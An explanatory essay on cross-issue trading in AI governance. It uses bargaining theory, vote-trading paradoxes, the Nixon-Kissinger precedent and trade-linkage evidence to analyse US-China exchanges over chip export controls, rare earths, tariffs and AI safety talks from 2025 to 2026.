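# Cross-issue trading and coalition stability in AI governance bargaining

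## What is being bargained over, and what counts as a trade across issues?

Issue linkage means making the outcome on one issue depend on the outcome on another. Two governments do this when they settle tariffs and pollution in a single treaty, as does a government that sells another country advanced computer chips on condition that the buyer tests its AI models for dangers. AI governance consists of the laws, treaties and voluntary commitments that steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. It leaves a lot of room for such deals because a fairly small number of parties meet repeatedly over many questions.

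Some of those questions are about hardware, such as which countries may buy the chips that train AI models (export controls). Others are about the models, such as who tests a new one before release, whether a bad result can block the release, what a developer must disclose after an incident, and who pays when a model does harm (liability). Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, became a prominent question in 2026. In the United States, another question is preemption, which is when a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Parties also bring in issues from outside AI, such as rare earth minerals and tariffs.

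### The parties and what they want

- Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, want to go on building and selling them under rules they can predict, but they disagree about the rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, is a request for national rules in the United States. At Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each lab and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws and would keep civil liability in force, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
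- Chip makers, above all Nvidia, want to sell to as many buyers as the law allows. That sets Nvidia against Anthropic, which backs stronger export controls, as Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported in 2025.
- The United States government wants to stay ahead of China, secure its minerals and regulate lightly at home. President Trump described its White House Accord, which six AI companies signed voluntarily in September 2026, as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).
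- China wants advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to these the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Feith (2026), before the Senate Banking Committee, judged China's best AI chips much less capable than American ones. Both are American witnesses, so their testimony is better evidence of what Washington thinks it holds than of what Beijing would pay for it.
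- The European Union wants companies that sell in its market to obey its AI Act, the law it adopted in 2024.
- Other states want supplies they can count on. The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a statement on AI supply chains, called a reliable supply chain indispensable to their economic security, and those of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* added a wish for policy that favours entrepreneurship and innovation.
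- Regulators and government testing bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, want to see models before the public does and to hear about incidents early.
- Legislatures want to write the rules themselves, and they compete over it. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft in circulation, the Great American AI Act, as Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted. The White House has proposed a framework of its own that would preempt state AI laws and create no new regulatory body, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

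### Concessions and disagreement points

A concession is something a party does, or stops doing, to its own disadvantage because another party values it. A lab makes a concession when it delays a release by three weeks so that a government can test the model, and gets something in return. The giver's loss can be much larger or smaller than the receiver's gain.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. If a lab and a government are negotiating over testing, it might be that the lab releases its model when it chooses and the government learns what the model can do when everyone else does. No party will knowingly accept less than its disagreement point, so parties have a reason to shift it before talks begin. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, gives an example from the economist Brian Copeland. If countries bind themselves to free trade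 and then negotiate over global pollution, a country that exports pollution-intensive goods enters the second talks in a stronger position, because free trade already commits it to pollute more if those talks fail. Countries that import those goods would rather settle both issues at once. Similarly, a state guaranteed a supply of chips before any talks on pacing would have less to fear if those talks collapsed.

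Two concessions make a trade only if each depends on the other. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, calls this conditionality and contrasts it with separation, a legal regime that forbids using sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in another. Plenty of AI policy that looks like bargaining is not trade in this sense. When Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access, the commitment did not depend on what other labs did. Amodei's plan for China is to seek coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", but he does not offer one in exchange for the other.

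### Why rivals race, and what repetition changes

Much of the theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma. In this game each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Take two rival labs, A and B, that can each hold back or race. The payoffs are invented, with A's first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
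| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races, B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei described the United States and China in nearly these terms, saying that if the two are neck and neck, it will "completely rationally make sense" for both to keep pushing unless there is very strong evidence of danger. Suppose such evidence convinced both players that the danger reduced the payoff from racing alone to 2. A would then do better to hold back if its rival held back, and would race only if its rival raced. The situation would still be hard, but it would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and trust might be enough to solve it.

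In a repeated game, the same players meet period after period and can respond to what the other did earlier. The United States and China would be playing one if each decided every year whether to keep honouring a shared limit on training runs. A player's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today, and a payoff of 3 every year starting now is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same stream is worth only 6. A lab that expects one company to capture the whole market within two years has a low discount factor because it gives little weight to the later benefits of cooperation.

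Repetition matters because no authority stands above states to enforce their promises. A country can leave an agreement whenever it expects to gain more from leaving than from staying. Long, Richardson and Stähler (2023) call this the sovereignty constraint in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements*. An agreement therefore has to enforce itself, and according to Conconi's summary of the research, it can do so when the long-run punishment for cheating outweighs the short-run temptation.

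### Coalitions, and three ways to spoil one

A coalition is the set of parties that have joined an agreement and act on it, such as four labs that all observe the same waiting period before using a new model to help build its successor. It is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

A free rider stays out of an agreement but benefits from the members' restraint. A fifth lab would be free riding if it kept training at full speed, took some of the four's customers and still benefited when their caution prevented accidents. A holdout withholds agreement that the others need, either because it objects or because it wants better terms. The fifth lab would be holding out if the pact took effect only once it signed, and it refused to sign until Congress preempted state AI laws. A defector joins and then breaks its commitment, as a lab would if it signed the pact and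 secretly began using its new model before the wait was over.

People use "defector" and "free rider" loosely, which leads to the wrong remedy. Inspectors can catch a defector, but they can't help with a free rider, who has promised nothing. Carraro and Marchiori write in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* that transfers and issue linkage are the most popular proposals for addressing free riding.

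### Negotiation, enforcement and participation linkage

The economist Giovanni Maggi's chapter "Issue Linkage", in the 2016 *Handbook of Commercial Policy*, sorts the research on linkage into three kinds. Conconi follows this scheme, and so does *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen 2022).

Negotiation linkage means settling two or more issues in one bargain so that the parties can trade concessions across issues. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization, governments had to accept most of the agreements as a package, so a country that wanted lower tariffs also took on rules about intellectual property and investment. An AI example would be an American bill that gave labs preemption of state AI laws and gave the government mandatory testing.

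Enforcement linkage happens after an agreement is signed, when a party answers a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on others too. The United States would be doing this if it suspended chip licences because China had concealed an AI incident it had promised to report. The players need not be the same on both issues. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, models a government that plays one game at home and another abroad, where a defection in the domestic game can trigger a breakdown of international cooperation, and vice versa. For example, China might drop a limit on training because the US government had failed to hold its own labs to the same limit.

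In participation linkage, members of an agreement give or withhold something on another issue to get outsiders to join. Economists usually model it as a threat of sanctions, but rewards follow the same principle. The European Union uses both in the tariff preferences it grants to developing countries. It can withdraw them from a country that violates the international conventions on forced labour, and it offers extra ones to vulnerable countries that ratify a list of conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring. A chip-exporting state could similarly license exports of its best chips only to countries that join a testing agreement.

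A single deal can contain all three kinds of linkage, but researchers study them with different tools. Vaaßen matches negotiation linkage with bargaining games, enforcement linkage with repeated games, and participation linkage with coalition-formation games, in which each player chooses whether to join.

Governments link issues much less often than this body of theory suggests. Vaaßen, drawing on Maggi, reports that separate agreements are far more common than pooled ones. This may be partly because pooled agreements take more work to think through. If two agreements each allow four combinations of strategies, negotiators have eight combinations to consider when they keep the agreements separate, but sixteen when they pool them. Maggi accepted this argument but wanted it tested on data.

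### Side payments, vote trades and threats

A side payment is money or another transfer that a party receives for accepting a deal that would otherwise leave it worse off. An example would be several governments compensating a chip-making country in cash for the sales it lost under an export ban, whereas giving it a concession on testing rules instead would be linkage. Cash could in principle rescue many deals that distribute gains unevenly, but governments rarely pay it, as Conconi observes. This is a large part of why linkage attracts so much interest, since a concession on a second issue can serve the same purpose.

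Legislators also trade across issues. One votes for a preemption bill, and in return a colleague votes for a bill on export controls. This resembles negotiation linkage, except that a legislative majority can bind the people who voted no. No majority can bind a state to a treaty or a lab to a voluntary pact, so any party that would do better at the disagreement point can stay out.

A plain threat offers its target nothing that the target did not already have. If a country that buys chips freely is told "Sign, or we cut off your chips," it loses the chips by refusing and gains only what the agreement itself brings by complying. But what the target "already" had depends on a baseline, and the parties dispute baselines. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), the deal that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in South Korea included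 a Chinese commitment to effectively eliminate "current and proposed" export controls on rare earths. That is a concession if measured from the day before the deal, but if measured from before China announced the controls, China was withdrawing a threat, part of which had not yet taken effect. China could make the same argument about American chip controls.

### The Nixon–Kissinger policy

The diplomatic use of "linkage" goes back to Richard Nixon's presidency. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's volume on the foundations of Nixon's foreign policy names linkage as one of three main themes and defines it as linking progress on foreign policy issues in dealings with the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, offered the Soviets trade and technology and expected restraint abroad in return.

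The Soviet Union did not show that restraint. McCauley, in *Cold War II 1979–1985*, dates the failure to the mid-1970s, when Soviet arms contributed to the communist victory in Vietnam and Soviet and Cuban activity in Africa was embarrassing Washington. Tompson lists seven African states that had declared Soviet-style socialism their aim by 1979.

The United States also had trouble delivering its side of the bargain. Senator Henry Jackson and others in Congress made normal tariff treatment depend on Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union as well as on Soviet conduct abroad. Kissinger objected, in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, that quiet diplomacy had already raised emigration from 400 people in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973. Moscow found the new terms humiliating and rejected them, so it never received much of the reward meant to encourage its restraint. The episode reflects poorly on linkage but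 is not a clear test of it, because Congress could block what Kissinger was offering.

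## When does trading concessions across issues leave every party better off?

Whether an exchange like the one Nixon and Kissinger sought can benefit both sides depends on how each side values what it gives up compared with what it gets. Take two states bargaining over AI. State A makes advanced chips and could ease its limits on exporting them. State B wants the chips and could let outsiders test its most capable models for dangers. The payoffs are invented, and measure each state's gain or loss against having no deal:

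| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A eases chip exports | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| B accepts outside testing | +6 | −3 | +3 |
| Both measures | +4 | +2 | +6 |

A would lose 2 by easing exports and B would lose 3 by accepting testing, so neither will act without getting something in return. If negotiators take the two questions separately, each state vetoes the measure that hurts it, and together they miss a total gain of 6. If negotiators offer the two measures as a package, A gains 4, B gains 2, and both should sign.

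### What the trade needs

Both states can gain from the trade only if they value the issues differently. Suppose the chips B received hurt A exactly as much as they helped B, say by 5, and testing hurt B as much as it helped A, say by 3. The package would then leave A with −2 and B with +2, and no change in the terms could make both better off, since anything one state gained the other would lose. A US official who thinks each chip sold to China hurts the United States as much as it helps China is in effect describing this second case. Much of the disagreement over whether chips can be part of a bargain is about which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

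Most concessions come in degrees. Suppose A eases a share *x* of its export limits and B accepts a share *y* of the testing, with the payoffs shrinking in proportion. A gains if 6*y* is greater than 2*x*, and B gains if 5*x* is greater than 3*y*, so both gain whenever *y*/*x* is between 1/3 and 5/3. Such a range exists if the product of the two gains (6 × 5 = 30) exceeds the product of the two losses (2 × 3 = 6). When each loss equals the other side's gain, the products are equal and there is no such range. A wide range guarantees that a deal exists, but it also leaves the parties a lot to disagree about. If A eases its limits fully, B would like to accept only a little more than a third of the testing, and A would like B to accept all of it.

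Linkage also matters less if the states can easily pay each other. B could buy the chip measure for 3, leaving A with +1 and B with +2, and A could buy the testing for 4, leaving A with +2 and B with +1. Neither deal would need the other. But governments seldom pay cash for concessions. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) used the economic theory of exchange to argue that in such cases linking issues could let nations complete more agreements that benefit all of them. In *Some Aspects of the Public-Choice Approach to International Economic Relations*, Willett (1980) restated that the issues should have "offsetting distributional patterns" and that direct side payments should not be feasible. Chips and testing offset each other because one favours B and the other favours A, whereas chips and chipmaking machines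 would not, since B gains from both.

Finally, each state has to believe that the other will deliver. Suppose both intend to keep their word, but A puts the chance of B allowing real tests at *p*, and B puts the chance of the chips arriving at *q*. A expects 6*p* − 2, so it signs only if *p* is above 1/3. B expects 5*q* − 3, so it signs only if *q* is above 3/5. B needs more confidence because its concession is larger relative to its reward. But B can count the chips as they arrive, while A may never know whether B showed the testers its best model.

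### Mutual gain or pressure?

Tollison and Willett did not think most linkage worked this way. Most of the well-publicised proposals of their time looked to them like attempts by countries to extend their dominance on one issue to others.

Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, considers that kind of linkage the more important to explain. From 1969 to 1972, the Nixon administration wanted Japan to limit its textile exports "voluntarily", and succeeded by tying textiles to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea posed a similar threat to the same industry, and Washington had similar leverage over them, yet Nixon and Kissinger resisted every effort to link security and trade there. Musgrave concludes that presidents choose the linkages that suit them. On this view, a powerful state treats the talks as an ultimatum game, in which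 one side makes a single offer and the other can only accept or reject it.

In the worked example, if A is the only seller of chips, it can demand a further concession that reduces B's gain by 1.9, and B will still sign for the remaining 0.1. Both states are better off than with no deal, so leaving every party better off is a weak test. It is even weaker if A imposed its export limits mainly to have something to trade away.

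### How a third issue can destroy the deal

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that negotiators choose which issues to negotiate. Adding or removing an issue can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but it can also shrink or destroy that zone.

Suppose B now asks A to make its AI companies liable in B's courts for any harm their models do there. A would lose 5 from this and B would gain 1:

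| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and testing | +4 | +2 | +6 |
| Liability in B's courts | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| All three | −1 | +3 | +2 |

A refuses the larger package. The parties could drop liability and return to the original pair, so the third issue prevents a deal only if something stops them from dropping it. B's parliament may have vowed not to ratify any deal without a liability clause, or the negotiators may have agreed at the start that no issue is settled until all are. A payment of between 1 and 3 from B to A would also save the larger package, but the states linked the issues because they could not easily make such payments.

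Sebenius warned that long agendas also bring complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and negotiating costs, which can offset the gains from trading concessions.

### Who pays for other people's trades?

So far "every party" has meant only the two negotiating states, A and B. If a third state, C, is a neighbour and rival of B and loses 7 when B gets the chips, A and B still gain 6 between them and still sign, but the three states together are worse off by 1.

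The research on vote trading in legislatures works this problem out most fully. Riker and Brams (1973), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, showed that trades can help every pair of legislators who make them and still leave everyone worse off. In their best-known example, which Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, set out in full, three voters decide six proposals by majority. Each number is what a voter gains or loses if the proposal passes:

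| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Without trading, all six proposals pass by two votes to one and each voter ends up with 2. But voter 2 badly wants to stop Y and cares less about X, while voter 3 badly wants to stop X and cares less about Y. So voter 2 hands over a vote on X in exchange for voter 3's vote on Y, and both proposals now fail. The other pairs find similar trades:

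| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade on X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 then trade on W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 then trade on T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every trade leaves each trader 2 better off and the remaining voter 6 worse off. A voter who refuses to trade while the other two go ahead ends up with −4, so refusing is no protection. Riker and Brams thought that occasional trading was probably good for society, but that it was dangerous for everyone to trade systematically. Uslaner and Davis (1975), in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, found the same paradox when proposals need unanimous support, so giving everyone a veto on each proposal is not enough to prevent it.

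Later theory is somewhat more encouraging. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that some finite sequence of trades always leads to a point where nobody wants to trade further. If groups of any size can trade together, that point is also Pareto optimal, which means that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. In the example, the three voters could meet, cancel all their trades and go from 0 back to 2 each. Pareto optimality does not guarantee that everyone ends up better off than they started, though, because two voters can be doing so well at the third's expense that they would never agree to go back.

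In a laboratory experiment reported in *Trading Votes for Votes* (Casella and Palfrey, 2017), committees of five people traded votes on two or three issues under three different sets of preferences. Under each set, at least two thirds of the final vote allocations were stable as the theory defines stability. The trades leading to those allocations fit the theory less well. A large share did not immediately benefit both traders, because people were accumulating votes on the issues they cared about most, apparently as a precaution. The data were also strong evidence against the idea that people were looking all the way ahead. In a survey of the whole field, Casella and Macé judge that vote trading is typically inefficient and improves on not trading only under strong assumptions.

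States at the table can refuse a package that would hurt them, but State C has no such protection because nobody asked it to sign. A series of two-party AI deals, each at the expense of the absent state, could leave all three states worse off, as happened to the three voters. A single negotiation among all three would at least give each a chance to object.

### Ratification at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which governments bargain with each other and also with the legislators, industries and voters at home who have to accept the result. A government's win-set is the range of deals that these domestic groups would accept, and an international agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap. A negotiator with a small win-set can get better terms by pointing to a hostile legislature, but if both sides' win-sets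 are small, they may not overlap.

Suppose A's president counts the loss from easing exports as 2, but A's legislature counts it as 7 because its members worry more about B's army. The package is worth 6 − 7 = −1 to the legislature, which votes it down. Adding another issue can help. If B also promises to report serious AI accidents to A, at a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 2 to A's legislature, the legislature comes out at +1, B still comes out at +1, and the deal passes. In *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, Mayer considers a different remedy, side payments to the domestic factions that would lose, and takes the view that the hardest bargaining is often within nations.

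Musgrave's formal model also has a president who proposes, and a congress and a foreign government that can each veto. Policy on each of two issues is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants 0 on both, the congress wants 1 on both, and the president wants 1/2 on both. Existing policy is at 3/4 on one issue and 1/4 on the other. The congress blocks any move down from 3/4 and the foreign government blocks any move up from 1/4, so neither policy changes if the issues are handled separately. If the president proposes 1/2 on both at once, the straight-line distance between policy and what the congress wants falls from about 0.79 to 0.71, and the foreign government's distance falls by the same amount, so both accept.

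This case fits the rule about unequal intensities, even though all three players give the two issues equal weight. In this model, a player minds a change more on the issue where policy is already further from what it wants, and the two vetoing players are far from what they want on different issues.

### Evidence from trade talks and alliances

Farm trade is a good test of whether linkage can overcome domestic resistance, because farmers in rich countries have defended their protection so successfully. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, used statistics and case studies to analyse American negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Japan and the EU were more likely to open their farm markets when an institution tied agriculture to industrial goods in one negotiation. Linkage changed who lobbied, because industrial exporters, who usually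 ignore disputes about oranges or rice, have reason to press for farm concessions when their own access to foreign markets depends on those concessions.

The trade rounds fit this account. Schoppa recalls in *Agricultural Trade* that negotiators in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s treated agriculture as a side issue, and Europe and Japan kept their farm protection while tariffs on manufactured goods fell. The Uruguay Round, which combined the issues in a single package, lowered barriers in both agriculture and industry. But Davis measured whether markets opened, not whether everyone gained, and many farmers would say they lost. Her result also depends on an institution that makes the link between issues credible, and AI has no equivalent of a trade round.

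Studies of signed agreements alone can overstate how well issue linkage works, because they omit talks where linkage may have been tried and failed. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) therefore covers both failed and successful negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. It matches talks that included an offer of trade concessions with similar talks that didn't, and finds that the offers raised the chance of agreement by around 36 percentage points. Matching only accounts for differences that researchers can observe, so some of the effect may come from governments offering trade when they already badly wanted the alliance. The finding also may not carry over to AI, because prospective allies share an enemy, whereas the states with most to trade over AI are each other's main rivals.

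Boram Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* is less encouraging about environmental clauses in American trade agreements. It finds that environmental groups facing the same deals with the same legal design split into supporters and opponents. The data cover the positions of 32 groups on ten agreements from 2002 to 2023, with 2,336 observations, each for one group, one agreement and one year. Under the usual theory, these clauses should win over environmental groups easily, because Americans care about them more than partner countries do, and partners mostly want access to the American market.

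Lee argues that the difference between the groups was whether they could get the clauses enforced. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance that a group supports a linkage is 5.7% if it has no ties to international environmental bodies, about 7% with five ties (the average), and 50.5% with 55 (the maximum). So the effect is large only for a few unusually well-connected groups. A matching result for opposition is fragile, and changes sign when Lee drops one group, the Sierra Club.

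Enforcing an agreement can take a lot of work. The trade agreement between the United States and Peru, for example, included rules against illegal logging. In 2012, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a conservation group, published a comparison of export permits issued under the treaty on endangered species with Peruvian inspectors' reports. In about a third of the cases it checked, the timber came from a site where inspectors had found no legal logging. The US trade office first asked Peru to verify a shipment in 2016, seven years after the agreement took effect. An outside-testing clause in an AI deal could easily be poorly enforced too if the people who wanted it had no way to check compliance.

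Legislators also respond to linkage in different ways. Lee (2023), in *Environmental issue linkage as an electoral advantage*, tracked members of the US House during the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). After negotiators agreed on an environmental side deal, pro-environment members in safe districts tended to withdraw their support for the treaty, while those in competitive districts increased theirs. NAFTA passed, but Lee (2026), in *Electoral logics of trade coalitions*, suggests that growing polarisation may make it harder to build support this way. If so, a president who adds a testing clause to win votes for a chip deal may lose some of the members it was meant to attract.

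### The case for separate, narrow agreements

One response to these difficulties is to keep the issues apart. In *Moving beyond competition*, a policy paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, Turobov, Coyle and Harding propose AI agreements limited to one field at a time, starting with agriculture, education, cybersecurity, environmental monitoring and healthcare. They argue that governments could begin at once through existing organisations and keep their autonomy in sensitive areas, and that early successes would build the trust needed for harder subjects.

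The evidence offers little support for the proposal. Turobov and colleagues analysed 714 policy documents from the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, and found that the four bodies' approaches to AI complement each other. But 508 of the documents come from the OECD and NATO, and China belongs to neither, so the finding is weak evidence that the United States and China could agree on anything. Cybersecurity is also an odd choice as a field with few security concerns, because the paper quotes NATO's position that a cyberattack can trigger its collective defence clause.

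Decades earlier, Willett had made a stronger argument for negotiating issues separately. Negotiation takes time and effort, and countries' stakes differ greatly from issue to issue, so it often makes sense to handle different problems in different forums and invite only the countries most affected by each. Loose principles backed by regular informal discussion can sometimes achieve more than a detailed treaty.

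The reply to both is that narrow agreements work where each side already gains from the issue taken alone. That isn't true of chips and testing, because A vetoes one and B vetoes the other, so separate forums would produce no agreement on either. Turobov and colleagues choose fields with few security sensitivities, which leaves out the issues where a trade is most needed.

Some negotiators would go further and hold back the easy agreements as leverage. Suppose cooperation on medical AI would give A and B 2 each, and that A's government now shares its legislature's view of chip exports, so that chips plus testing gives A −1 and B +2. All three together would give A 1 and B 4, which is better for both than no deal, but A would prefer the medical agreement alone, which gives it 2. A will accept the package only if B can credibly threaten to block medical cooperation otherwise, so linkage is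 again being used as pressure. If the aim is mutual gain, the two states should settle medical AI separately, and B should look for another concession to offer, one from which A would gain more than B would lose.

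## What have states actually traded over AI?

The United States and China come closest to states A and B in the worked example. The United States controls the best AI chips, and China builds models that Washington would like to know more about. Their leaders met four times between October 2025 and November 2026 without agreeing to exchange chips for model testing. They mostly traded concessions on tariffs, minerals and farm goods. They also made a few modest AI agreements, but neither government visibly gave up anything to get them.

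| Step | United States gave | China gave | Conditional on each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, October 2025 | Suspended a new export rule for a year | Suspended new rare-earth controls for a year | Yes |
| H200 licences, from December 2025 | Permission to buy older Nvidia chips | Nothing in public | No |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold AI talks | The same | Only in that talks need two sides |
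| Washington, September 2026 | AI incident channel; tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods | The same | Tariffs yes; no visible link between tariffs and AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken commitment on humans in military AI | The same | Mutual, but unwritten |

China had already tried to link the two issues at AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024. Its officials tied progress on safety to the removal of the chip controls that Washington had imposed in October 2022, according to former Biden officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), but Washington kept the controls.

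### The Busan swap

On 29 September 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that its export restrictions on blacklisted companies would also cover firms majority-owned by those companies. This "affiliates rule" mattered for AI because the blacklist includes Chinese chip makers and AI developers. On 9 October, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each agreed to suspend his country's new measure for a year.

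This was the most clearly conditional of the US–China exchanges. Kharon (2025), a company that researches sanctions and export controls, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that Washington was suspending its rule "in return for" China's suspension. The Chinese commerce ministry also announced both suspensions together. Bessent described a second exchange in the same deal, in which the United States lowered tariffs and China agreed to reduce the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl.

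But the American rule was a month old and the Chinese controls were three weeks old, so on these two measures the swap only returned both countries to where they had been in mid-September. In Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*, the analyst Joe Mazur said the outcome vindicated China's strategy of "never striking first but always striking back". If governments can trade new restrictions for relief from other restrictions, each has a reason to invent more. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, warned in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that escalating to de-escalate had become a dead end that hurt companies and allies without creating stable leverage.

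The two sides also seem to disagree about the terms of the Busan deal. Triolo told The Korea Times that Chinese officials see any new US control as a violation, but in its fact sheet the White House promised to suspend only one export control, the affiliates rule. It also said that China's new general licences in effect removed the controls China had imposed since 2023, but Kharon noted that the deal did not appear to cover the rare-earth restrictions of April 2025.

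Chinese rare-earth deliveries have been disappointing, and the United States spent much of 2026 negotiating for shipments it thought it had already secured. In May, Tech Times (2026) reported that exports were still about 50 per cent below their pre-restriction level. That month China promised to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In September the two governments were still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

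The suspensions were also temporary. According to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, the affiliates rule was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless Washington changed it. In September the leaders extended the wider truce only to 10 January 2027. A short term limits how much either side can lose if the other cheats, but it also makes the concession less valuable to a company deciding where to build a factory.

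### Chip licences and revenue shares

The Busan meeting did not settle China's access to Nvidia chips. The US government handled that question through licences, on terms it agreed mainly with Nvidia.

Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, to comply with American export rules. Early in Trump's second term, the administration banned H20 exports to China anyway. It reversed the ban in the summer of 2025 and then asked for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that the chip's return was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which would make it a trade across issues. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

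On 8 December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a more powerful chip but not its best. Under the terms set by a Commerce Department regulation in January 2026, Nvidia pays the US government 25 per cent of the proceeds. Tech Times reported that by May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Buyers had paused their orders on guidance from Beijing, and the Chinese government suspected tampering because the chips had to be routed through US territory.

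Under the revenue share, an American company pays its own government, so the payment is not a Chinese concession in return for the licence. If Nvidia raised its prices to cover the share, Chinese buyers would bear some of the cost, but the Chinese government would still have conceded nothing on AI. The sums are also modest. Analysts cited by Tech Times estimated that a working licence system would bring Nvidia $3.5 to $4 billion a year from China, and Washington's quarter of that would be at most $1 billion.

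Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that more chips for China would mean fewer for American firms and a smaller American lead in AI. If McGuire is right, Washington was accepting a strategic loss in return for a fee.

### AI agreements at three summits

The Beijing summit in May 2026 produced many commercial commitments. China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028 (prorated for 2026), on top of its earlier soybean commitments. The two governments also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House fact sheet does not mention AI, and the leaders signed no AI document. On 19 May, a Chinese spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue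 on AI* (2026).

It is harder to say what China received in return for its purchases. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington publicized deals while Beijing publicized a doctrine of "strategic stability" between the two countries. Washington's recognition of that doctrine may matter a lot to Beijing and require little of Washington, which would make it well suited to a trade, but neither government said it was given in exchange for the aircraft purchases.

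China also had its own reasons to talk about AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote in the DigiChina forum that part of the momentum before the summit came from Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable hacking abilities. Beijing at first suspected hype, or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. It then worried that American companies would have cyber capabilities that China lacked, and that Chinese telecom and logistics networks would be exposed to them. A government with that worry will discuss AI misuse without being offered concessions in return.

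At the Washington summit in September, the leaders turned the promised talks into a formal dialogue and added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to pursue more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

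Each country's tariff cut depends on the other's. But the September result was a consensus on recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US, China agree on favourable tariff for $30 bn non-sensitive goods* (2026). The recommendations covered goods such as seafood and medical devices from the United States and toys and holiday decorations from China. The tariff deal was still unfinished the week before the leaders met again in November, and there is no public sign that the AI channel depended on the deal.

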